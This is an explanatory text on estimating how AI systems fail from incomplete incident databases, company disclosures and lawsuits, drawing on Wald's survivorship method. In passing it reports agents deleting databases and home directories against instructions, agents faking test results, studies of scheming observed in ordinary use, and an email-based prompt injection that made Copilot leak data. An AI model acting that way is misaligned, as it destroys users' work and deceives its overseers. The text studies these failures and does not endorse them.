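# Inferring how AI systems fail from incomplete and selectively reported deployment data

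## Why records of AI failures give a distorted picture

Most of what researchers, regulators and AI companies know about how AI systems fail comes from deployment data, which is any record of how a system behaved in real use. These records include system logs, user feedback, incident reports, news stories, and flags from monitors, which are automated classifiers or models that scan traffic for suspected failures. An incident is a recorded event in which, by someone's account, an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

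Records of AI failures are few compared with the amount of AI use. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that draws on news coverage, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, ChatGPT alone had roughly 850 million weekly users. A failure reaches a public database only if someone notices it, attributes it to the AI, writes it down, reports it and gets the report accepted, and some kinds of failure are far more likely than others to pass all these steps. Inferring how AI systems fail from these records therefore requires care and some terminology.

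A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, and an incident is one occurrence of it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The failure mode is an agent running a destructive command that its user had forbidden, and one incident is not enough to tell how often this has happened.

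### The three factors in every count

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a failure, such as conversations, agent runs or miles driven. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. The capture probability is the chance that a failure which happened ends up in the data set under study. For any failure mode *i*, the three combine by multiplication:

**expected records of failure mode *i* = exposure × failure rate × capture probability**

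"Expected" here means the long-run average, and the actual count will vary around it. The capture probability depends on the data set as well as on the failure. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer about a train time may be almost certain to appear in the company's logs but have almost no chance of being reported in a newspaper.

Two hypothetical AI systems are used equally often. System A rarely fails, but its failures are easy to see, perhaps because a person reads its answers as it gives them. System B fails ten times as often, but it works in the background and few people check its output.

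| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 1,000 |
| Capture probability | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected records | 10 | 5 |

B fails ten times as often as A, but ranking the systems by their records would make A look twice as bad as B. The comparison is off by a factor of 20, the ratio of the two capture probabilities.

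Collecting more of the same data makes the wrong ranking more convincing. With 10 records for A and 5 for B, a cautious reader might put the gap down to luck. With a hundred times the use, A would have about 1,000 records and B about 500. Luck would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap, but the ranking would still be backwards.

### Why the count cannot be taken apart

We cannot estimate the capture probability, the chance that a failure is recorded, from the records alone. Statisticians who study under-reported crime and disease have long understood why, and *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) sets out the mathematics. If the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λ, and each event is recorded independently with probability *p*, then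 the number of records follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*p*. Every pair of λ and *p* with the same product therefore fits the data equally well. For example, we would expect ten records from 10 failures with perfect capture, from 100 failures with 10% capture, or from 10,000 failures with 0.1% capture.

Starting with no preference for particular values doesn't help either. Bradshaw and Blei cite a 1998 result by Moreno and Girón, who gave both unknowns standard "uninformative" priors (starting assumptions meant to favour no particular value) and found that the expected number of true events was infinite.

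In the college data, reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the student population stayed close to 10.6 million, so growth in the number of students doesn't explain the rise. Assaults might have become more common, or students might have become more willing to report them, which would be good news. To choose between these explanations, Bradshaw and Blei had to use a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. They concluded that reporting rates had probably risen across the student population as a whole.

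*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves the same limit for problems that residents report to their city. The solution is also the same across these fields. According to *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), an analyst must add information from outside the counts, such as a subset of cases known to be fully reported.

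The problem is usually worse for AI than for colleges, since companies seldom publish how much their systems are used either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham and colleagues both identify the same three confounded factors in AI incident counts: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how readily anyone reports the harm. A rising count could come from any of them.

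### Survivorship bias and reporting bias

Some failures are more likely than others to be recorded, and the resulting distortions in the data are called selection effects. If every failure were equally likely to be recorded, counts would at least rank failure modes correctly at equal exposure.

Survivorship bias is a selection effect in which the worst outcomes are missing from the record. Coding agents can cause it by deleting their own logs. Willison (2025) posted the diagnosis of an accident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had run a deletion command that listed three project folders and the user's entire home directory. In this case, a log containing the command survived. If the only log had been in the home directory, it could have been deleted with everything else, whereas a log stored there would survive if an agent wrongly deleted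 only a folder of tests. An engineer who gathered such logs from users' machines would conclude that wrongful deletions are mostly small.

Evidence of failures can also go missing during ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damage users' files, describes a script buried in a routine software build that leaks and corrupts the user's private key, leaving the user with no record of the damage once the command has finished.

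Reporting bias is a selection effect in which people's choices about what to report shape the record. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers public posts on X about AI systems that appear to deceive users or work against them. It notes that the behaviour has to be dramatic enough to post about, that the user has to know enough to see that it is odd, and that developers inside companies may be bound by confidentiality. A hobbyist whose agent fakes a test result might therefore post a screenshot, while a bank's programmer who sees the same thing might only tell a colleague, which leaves the bank's case out of the public record.

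User ratings can even record a failure as a success. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked weakening users' control over their own beliefs, values or decisions. It reports from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. An analyst who searched for this failure mode only among the thumbs-down ratings would miss many cases.

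Selective reporting can hide the gravest failures, but news coverage often makes them more visible, so the record can't be corrected in a single direction. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that its sources favour acute, alarming events with a legal trail. A child's slowly growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. All 1,331 accounts also came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Whether a failure is recorded therefore depends on how sudden the harm was, who suffered it and how famous the company is, as well as how bad the harm was.

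### Three questions that need different data

People use incident records to learn which failure modes exist, how common each one is, and whether it is getting worse. A data set can be good enough for one of these purposes but useless for the others.

To establish that a failure mode exists, one well-documented case will do, however strange the route by which it surfaced. Kumar and colleagues have assembled 487 records of events involving AI agents, and this is the use to which they put them. Their catalogue contains 92 failures with no attacker involved, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing material unprompted. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case begins with an attacker planting an instruction. A developer who relied on those tests alone would never exercise a kind of failure that has already caused real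 losses. (The authors' employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose, but the gap is easy to verify from the design of the tests.)

A lack of records does not show that a failure mode is absent. If a system is used 1,000,000 times, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a capture probability of 1%, there will be on average 100 failures and one record. Under the Poisson model, there is a 37% chance of no record at all. Abraham and colleagues accordingly label the earliest phase of their scheme "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against treating it as proof that the harm is absent.

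Estimating a failure rate from a count of recorded failures requires knowing both how much the systems were used (exposure) and how likely a failure was to be recorded (capture probability). Proportions within a catalogue can't substitute for that rate. Kumar and colleagues' main sample consists of records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. In that sample, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents describe real harm, compared with 8% of those on simple assistants. This gap largely reflects how each event became public, so it is not a reliable measure of the danger of autonomy. Attacks or accidents in the field account for 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents, but only 7 of the 83 on assistants. Nearly all the rest come from researchers who demonstrated or disclosed a weakness, usually before anyone came to harm. Dropping the ten largest sources from the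 sample raises the overall share with real harm from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues write, "Counts track who publishes", and they rightly decline to rank vendors or estimate failure rates.

In one respect, it is easier to tell whether a failure mode is getting worse than to estimate how often it occurs. Between two periods, the ratio of expected records equals the ratio of exposures times the ratio of failure rates times the ratio of capture probabilities. If the capture probability has stayed constant, its ratio is 1, so an analyst can follow the trend in the failure rate without knowing what fraction of failures the data set contains. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases distort trends less than they distort absolute figures.

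The share of AI failures that gets reported may not be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that under-reporting heavily dominates. If so, a flat count can conceal a growing number of failures.

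Changes in exposure, meaning how much people use AI systems, can mislead just as badly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm American users had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. These harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same two years, the matching entries in the AI Incident Database went from 2 to 12. Someone with only the database would have seen a sixfold deterioration when each conversation was probably becoming safer, although total harm was still growing. The improvement per conversation is uncertain because the estimates apply OpenAI's figures for its own product to the whole market, and the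 paper's uncertainty model gives a 59% probability that exposure rose without harm per conversation rising too. The database also captured very few failures, with its two entries for 2024 amounting to less than one in a million of the estimated harmful conversations that year.

### Operational research

Wartime scientists faced the same problem and developed some of the methods for dealing with it. Operational research is the scientific study of military operations from their own records; Morse and Kimball (1950) say its purpose is to give those in charge a quantitative basis for decisions. It began in Britain shortly before the Second World War, and the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) traces the name to work on radar during the air exercises of 1938. The physicist Patrick Blackett formed a research group for Anti-Aircraft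 Command in 1940, then led sections at Coastal Command from 1941 and at the Admiralty from 1942. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* recounts that the Statistical Research Group was formed at Columbia University in 1942, at first to simplify and develop a British theory of air combat. Its members included the economist Milton Friedman and the mathematician Abraham Wald, who devised a way to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that came back. These analysts could seldom watch the events they studied. Bomber Command's section had to work out what happened to aircraft over enemy territory, but the crews who could best have explained a loss were dead or in prison camps. The accounts of crews who returned were also flawed. When the Prime Minister's statisticians examined photographs from night raids in the summer of 1941, they concluded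 that only about a quarter of the bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had done so.

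## Tracing what each source of AI failure data leaves out

Bomber Command knew which of its aircraft had failed to return, but nobody keeps an equivalent list of AI failures. An analyst therefore has to begin by listing every point at which a failure can drop out of the record. Mengesha and colleagues provide a checklist by describing the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and scope.

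Two of their examples differ sharply in how likely the failure is to be reported. In one, an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes.

A harm can be detected only if it takes a form that someone could notice. The chatbot's user reads the answer on a screen. A rejected borrower sees only one refusal, and the pattern is visible only to someone who compares decisions across postcodes. Attribution requires somebody to recognise the harm as an AI failure. This is easy with a chatbot, but a borrower may blame their income or a bank clerk. Then someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive. The chatbot's user takes a screenshot. The lender may hold the scores, but in the example it replaces the model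 before anyone has named the problem.

Disclosure means the record reaches someone who reports it. Strangers repost the screenshot, but no borrower can afford to bring a claim over the lending decisions, and no journalist covers them. The report then has to get into the database, which is more likely if it is in English. It also has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A single shocking answer fits easily, but a persistent bias in lending decisions is hard to record as an event with a date.

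The percentages below are invented to show how the losses combine. Each is the chance that a failure passes a stage, given that it passed every stage above it, so the percentages can be multiplied even if the stages are related.

| Stage | Chatbot's shocking answer | Credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 30% |
| Attribution | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | 90% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 80% | 10% |
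| Capture by the database | 80% | 30% |
| Scope | 95% | 80% |
| **All six stages** | **49%** | **0.1%** |

About half of the chatbot failures would reach the database, compared with roughly one in 900 of the credit failures. If both kinds of failure happened equally often, the database would contain more than 450 chatbot entries for every credit entry.

Moderate losses at each stage can leave most failures out of a record. If failures have an 80% chance of passing each of six stages, only 26% get through them all. With a 50% chance, only 1.6% do. Fixing a single stage can still leave most failures out. If lenders disclosed every credit failure that reached the disclosure stage, ten times as many would enter the database, but that would still be only about 1% of all credit failures.

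The funnel describes only losses, but databases also gain entries that don't correspond to a separate failure. For some sources, these extra entries matter as much as the losses.

### Databases built on news reports

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who send in reports, mostly news articles, and on editors who decide whether a report describes a new incident. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them around May 2026. By September, its front page showed incident number 1,677.

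A small group of people makes most of the submissions. Of the 5,866 submissions that the database had received by the time of that count, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in an earlier snapshot, from May 2024. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the most prolific submitters are current or former editors of the database, and that most other people have sent in a single report. Contributors told the database's operators that they mostly submit articles they come across, though some run keyword searches, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what they read. In the 2024 snapshot, the most common sources were all British or American outlets, led by *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New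 York Times*.

This makes the pace of additions hard to interpret. The *AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 for the next three months (Atherton, 2026), and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, August 2026). The jump might reflect more failures, more news coverage, or more editing. Atherton had submitted 23% of the incidents in the 2024 snapshot, so a change in one person's working hours could noticeably change the count.

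Entries in an incident database also don't correspond one-to-one with failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter this as one incident or as one for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. The same difficulty arises when a popular chatbot makes a similar mistake with thousands of users.

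Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025. Six concern individual people, three describe safety tests, and three are composite stories about a wider pattern. Together they represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories. The number of entries therefore reflects editorial decisions and is a poor guide to the number of failures.

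The database also has little information about why systems failed. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had one by March 2025. Journalists rarely have the technical details. Richards and colleagues mention an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. One researcher identified 24 sources of risk from reports on that crash, but only because official investigators had published their findings.

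The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It relies on software instead of human submitters. A news service groups articles that cover the same AI-related event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December 2026, the monitor's page listed a combined total of about 19,565.

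Much of that size comes from repetition. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so the monitor may log a second incident if a newspaper covers a case again a week later, perhaps because a family has sued. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and composite stories, they had three individual cases left.

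Composite stories also make the count too low. In March 2026 the monitor added an entry titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026), which summarises a study of nearly 700 cases. A single record can therefore represent hundreds of failures, even though some other failures have several records each.

For a source like this, the basic formula must use the average number of records per failure, which can exceed one, instead of the capture probability. If a much-publicised failure has a 49% chance of entering the monitor and produces three entries whenever it does, each such failure yields about 1.5 records on average. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. Their argument is convincing for harmful conversations, which mostly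 stay private. It is less reliable for deaths that newspapers cover for months, so an analyst should remove duplicate records of those deaths before treating the count as a minimum.

The OECD's page also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak evidence of greater safety, because the share depends on the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use. A run of stories about AI stocks would lower the percentage even if every system kept failing as often as before.

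A third collection, AIAAIC, gathers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies" from public submissions. It held 905 entries in May 2024, when Agarwal and Nene examined it. The United States accounted for 46.9% of them, followed by Britain with 6.5% and China with 5.9%. India, the world's most populous country, had 2.3%. Banking and financial services, where the credit-scoring case would belong, made up only 4.4%. AIAAIC does not publish its contributors' details, so outsiders can't check whether it depends on a few people as heavily as the AI Incident Database does. The two collections are also not independent, since AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. A case may appear in both only because one copied it from the other.

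All three collections contain entries that don't involve a deployed system failing. Incident 1,677 in the AI Incident Database concerns air pollution and noise from gas turbines that xAI reportedly ran without permits to power a data centre. The newest entry in the OECD monitor on 2 December 2026 was a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT. One AIAAIC entry is about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. These may all be real harms or disputes, but anyone counting failures in use has to exclude them.

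### Slow harms and missing victims

Researchers who combine these databases inherit their gaps. The child-safety study *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Its annotators assigned each incident one main failure mode and, where the report allowed, one harm to the individual child and one wider harm. They recorded sexualisation as the individual harm in 316 incidents, sexual exploitation in 131, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. The study warns against concluding from these counts that sexualisation outweighs slower harms such as dependency.

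One of its cases shows how a slow harm does get recorded. A 14-year-old formed a relationship over several months with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented personas, and then died by suicide. The annotators coded the harm as loss of life and the failure mode as the chatbot's misleadingly human design. If another child became just as attached but only withdrew from friends, there would probably be no lawsuit or news story, and so no incident record.

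The coding rules also conceal some harms, because annotators could assign each incident only one harm to the individual. The study's list of these harms includes desensitisation and stigmatisation. No incident received either label, but children may still have suffered both. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates and passed them around. The annotators filed the case under sexualisation, so any stigma the girls suffered went uncounted.

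The Almendralejo case also shows why a company's own records can leave out the victims. The girls had never used the app, so they had no conversation to rate and no account from which to complain. The students who did use it got what they wanted, so an analyst with access to all the app's user feedback might have found nothing wrong.

Even in the public record, the girls' experience would have been reported second-hand, as every account in the study was. News reports and court documents can establish that images circulated, but they are less likely to record how the harm developed from the child's point of view. The study also didn't code the country or the reporting channel, so it can't show where children's cases are most likely to be missing from the record.

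### Agent failures reported by researchers and users

General databases record few details about AI agents, such as how independently an agent was acting or what triggered the failure. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to collect these details. They searched 17 types of source, including software-vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records as of 5 September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting word-for-word quotation, and they set aside 52 leads that didn't meet this requirement. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so the check can't measure how often two people would independently agree.

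The registry avoids much of the OECD monitor's repetition and separates real harm from demonstrations. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. Kumar and colleagues classed this as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The split between the two depends heavily on how each event became public.

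| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a weakness to or by a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Well over half of the records, 285 in all, come from people who were looking for weaknesses, and only five of those involve real harm. The largest single source is embracethered.com, an independent security-research site, which supplies 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. The failures that site covers will therefore look common among AI agents, while mistakes that companies quietly fix won't appear in the records.

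Kumar and colleagues have good reasons besides uneven publishing for not estimating failure rates. They have no count of agent runs to divide by. Merging duplicates shows how often their sources repeated one another, but not how many events every source missed. A malware campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, as does a single deleted database. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish how any safeguard performed, and people seldom publicise an attack that a safeguard stopped. The agent's level of tool access is unknown in every record, which is an awkward gap in a catalogue of systems that act through software tools.

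Users' public posts are a source of failure reports that doesn't depend on newsrooms or security researchers. *Scheming in the wild* searches posts on X for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. It collects only posts that match its search terms and contain either an image or a link to a shared chat. After an initial screening, it keeps reports that score at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence, then merges reports of the same event. From more than 183,420 transcripts, this process produced 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

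That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but it is not a rate of scheming, because the posts were selected using search terms. The method is useful because it quickly picks up events too small or technical for a newspaper. It found several behaviours in ordinary use that researchers had previously reported only from experiments. The evidence is also better than hearsay. According to the paper, nobody can doctor a shared chat link, but it makes no such claim about screenshots, where failures by coding agents usually appear.

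The filter misses deception that users don't notice. If an agent fakes a test result and the user believes it, the user won't post a screenshot. The collection will therefore over-represent clumsy concealment and miss successful concealment, which is more dangerous. It is also skewed towards people who use X, which was chosen partly because many professional AI users and people interested in AI safety post there.

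Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion of scheming seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Wider use of agents and more frequent misbehaviour might each explain the rest, but the posts alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

### Company disclosures and lawsuits

AI companies can see far more of their systems' behaviour than outsiders can, and they publish some of what they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compiled several of the published counts. OpenAI's include notices received under the European Union's Digital Services Act, moderation actions taken on its own initiative, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic's include banned accounts and reports to the same centre.

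All these counts tend to rise with spending on detection. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who break the rules. If the first catches 200 of them and the second catches 600, the second will report three times as many violations. A reader who took the reports at face value would prefer the first company, even though it missed 800 rule-breakers and the second missed 400.

The same effect makes changes within a company harder to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's combined moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12%. If OpenAI also got better at finding violations, the true rate of violations may have fallen further.

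A policy change can dominate a company's moderation counts. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let people share chats through discoverable links, and the resulting bulk deletion made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. The insurance paper excludes these deletions from its index. Including them would have made the 2024 count of such actions more than five times as large, which could have hidden real growth in moderation between 2024 and 2025.

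Even a clean count of account bans and moderation actions mostly measures what users do or try to do, rather than how AI systems fail. It also mixes harm that happened with harm that the company prevented. If an agent wiped a law-abiding customer's hard drive, the incident would probably not appear in any of these figures.

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe cases of deliberate misuse. Anthropic, for instance, published a report in November 2025 on what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Such reports can give technical detail that newspapers lack, and they are good evidence that a method of attack exists. But a company can describe only the operations it caught, and it chooses which of those to publish. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether AI-related cyberattacks were becoming more harmful per opportunity, and classed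 the question as unanswerable, partly because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

Lawsuits are one of the few sources that neither a company nor a newsroom controls. The insurance paper reports 411 separate cases in a George Washington University database, 173 of which involved generative or other advanced AI and began between 2023 and 2025. A lawsuit can bring out documents that a company would not otherwise publish, but it requires a claimant with money or a willing lawyer, and a harm that the law recognises. The borrowers in the credit-scoring example lack these. The number of filings also depends on the legal market, so a successful claim may encourage others without any change in the technology.

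Legal reporting requirements might eventually fill some of these gaps, but they still cover only a small part of AI use. For now, the conclusions an analyst can safely draw depend on which of the following filters the data have passed through.

| Source | Filter | Direction of bias | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News coverage, a few prolific submitters, human editors | Towards sudden harms, large American companies and English-language stories | Showing that a failure mode has occurred; a minimum count after checking each entry |
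| OECD monitor | News coverage, then sorting by language models | As above, with extra entries for long-running stories | Finding new cases quickly; counts only after removing duplicates and composite stories |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions from undisclosed contributors | Towards the United States and public controversies | Finding examples, including disputes that other databases might exclude |
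| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | The three databases above, then one individual harm per incident | Away from slow harms and children's own accounts | Describing which harms to children become public |
| Agent Incident Registry | Publication by researchers, vendors, courts or the press | Towards weaknesses that security researchers investigate | Finding failure modes that existing tests omit |
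| *Scheming in the wild* | Users of X who notice odd behaviour and post evidence of it | Towards visible misbehaviour; successful deception is missing | Showing that behaviour seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use |
| Company counts | Each company's detection tools and reporting rules | Upwards with spending on detection; towards misconduct by users | Following one company's enforcement while its methods stay the same |
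| Threat reports | Misuse that a company caught and chose to publish | Towards detected and striking operations | Showing that a method of attack exists |
| Lawsuits | Claimants with resources and a recognised legal claim | Towards harms that courts can compensate | Obtaining detailed evidence about particular cases |

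## Estimating the missing cases from the survivors: Wald's aircraft method

An incident database contains only the failures that got past its filters. Wartime analysts had a similar problem with bombers, because they could count the holes in the planes that came home but not in the planes that crashed. Around 1943, Abraham Wald of the Statistical Research Group wrote eight memoranda on how to estimate the missing damage. The Center for Naval Analyses published them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

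Wald could estimate a good deal about the planes that did not return, but only by combining the damage on the survivors with facts from other sources. The method is useful for AI only where someone has equivalent facts about AI systems.

### The basic equation

Wald started with the number of planes that went into combat, the number that failed to return, and the number of hits each returning plane had taken. Nobody knew how many hits the missing planes had taken.

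Let *a*₀ be the proportion of all planes that went into combat, including the missing ones, that returned with no hits. Let *a*₁ be the proportion that returned with one hit, and so on up to *a*ₙ, where *n* is the largest number of hits on any returning plane. Let *Q*₁ be the chance that a plane survives one hit, *Q*₂ the chance that it survives two, and so on.

Wald's simplest derivation begins with an imaginary enemy who fires dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it.

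1. With dummy bullets, every plane would return, and analysts could count the hits on all of them. Call the proportion with exactly *i* hits *b*ᵢ.
2. With live bullets, only a fraction *Q*ᵢ of those planes return, so *a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ × *Q*ᵢ.
3. Dividing both sides by *Q*ᵢ gives *b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ.
4. Every plane with no hits returns, so the planes with at least one hit make up 1 − *a*₀ of the total.

Adding up the *b*ᵢ for one hit, two hits and so on gives Wald's basic equation:

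**a₁/Q₁ + a₂/Q₂ + … + aₙ/Qₙ = 1 − a₀**

Each term scales up the number of survivors to account for the missing planes. If half of all planes hit three times survive, each one that returns counts as two.

The equation has a separate unknown for each number of hits, so on its own it has many solutions. Wald first solved it by assuming that every hit is equally dangerous, however many the plane has already taken. If *q* is the chance of surviving one hit, the chance of surviving two is *q*², three is *q*³, and so on. Only one value of *q* between 0 and 1 then fits the data.

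In Wald's first example, 400 planes go into combat and 20 fail to return. Of the 380 survivors, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Dividing each number by 400 gives:

**0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20**

If *q* were 1, meaning that hits never brought a plane down, the left side would be only 0.15. If *q* were 0.8, it would be about 0.225. The two sides match when *q* is 0.851, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. We can use this value to fill in the data on the missing planes.

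| Hits | Planes that returned | Chance of surviving that many hits | Estimated planes with that many hits | Estimated planes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 85.1% | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 72.4% | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 61.6% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 52.5% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 44.6% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **80.0** | **20.0** |

The 60 damaged survivors had taken 102 hits in total, none of them fatal. Someone who looked only at these planes would conclude that a hit never brings a plane down.

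The table classifies each lost plane by the number of hits it would have taken if the bullets had been dummies. Many of them went down before taking that many hits. Wald calculated that the first hit brought down about 12 of the 20 lost planes.

The dummy bullets puzzle some readers, including the mathematician Bill Casselman, whose *The Legend of Abraham Wald* derives the equation by working backwards from the most heavily damaged planes. Two planes returned with five hits. If 85.1% of planes survive a fifth hit, about 2.35 planes must have taken one. Those planes had survived a fourth hit, as had the two that returned with exactly four. That makes 4.35 survivors, so about 5.1 planes must have taken a fourth hit. Continuing in this way gives 80 planes that took at least one hit. Adding the 320 with none brings the total to 400, as it should.

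The planes in Wald's second example face far heavier fire. Only 30% return without a hit, and 20% are lost, compared with 5% in the first example. Yet *q* is 0.87, almost the same as before. Wald pointed out that the chance of taking a hit does not affect the chance that a hit is fatal. The equation separates the two, which a count of losses cannot do.

### How much the assumptions matter

The value of 0.851 depends on the assumption that enemy fire caused every loss. Suppose 10 of the 20 missing planes had crashed through engine trouble without being hit. The right-hand side of the equation would fall from 0.20 to 0.175, and *q* would rise to about 0.915. The estimated chance of a hit bringing down a plane would drop from 15% to 8.5%, even though the data on the returning planes would be the same.

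Wald also considered the case where hits are not equally dangerous. A plane with three holes may be weaker than an undamaged one, so he allowed the chance of surviving each further hit to stay the same or fall by any amount. The equation then has no single solution, but it still gives a minimum for each chance of survival.

| Hits | Chance of survival if every hit is equally dangerous | Minimum if later hits may be more dangerous |
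|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 52% | 28% |
| 5 | 45% | 9% |

The minimum for five hits comes from an extreme case, consistent with the data, in which all 20 missing planes had taken exactly five. Two planes returned with five hits, so 2 out of 22, or 9%, would have survived. The weaker assumption lowers the minimum for five hits from 45% to 9%, but barely changes it for one or two hits.

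A more specific assumption narrows the range. In another example, 9% of the planes are lost, and Wald assumes that the chance of surviving each hit is between 80% and 90% of the chance of surviving the one before. The chance of surviving one hit then lies between 0.844 and 0.974, and the chance of surviving five lies between 0.094 and 0.149. Someone who doubted the 80% and 90% figures would need a wider range.

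In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) sees these ranges as a forerunner of partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski later developed. In partial identification, the analyst reports all the values that the data and the stated assumptions allow, instead of choosing one. This makes it easier to see which conclusions come from the data and which from the assumptions.

Wald had so far ignored chance variation by treating the number of planes as very large. The sixth memorandum accounts for it but again assumes that every hit is equally dangerous. Of 500 planes, 400 return with no hits and 75 with one to five. The best estimate of *q* is 0.850. To measure the uncertainty due to chance, Wald calculated how much the left side of the basic equation would typically vary between missions of this size, then solved the equation again with the right side raised and lowered accordingly.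 The 95% confidence limits are 0.801 and 0.912, and the 99% limits are 0.787 and 0.935.

Even with 500 planes, the chance that a hit is fatal could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5% to 21.3%. This range accounts only for random variation. If engine trouble had caused half the losses, data from more missions would narrow the range around the wrong value.

### Finding the vulnerable parts

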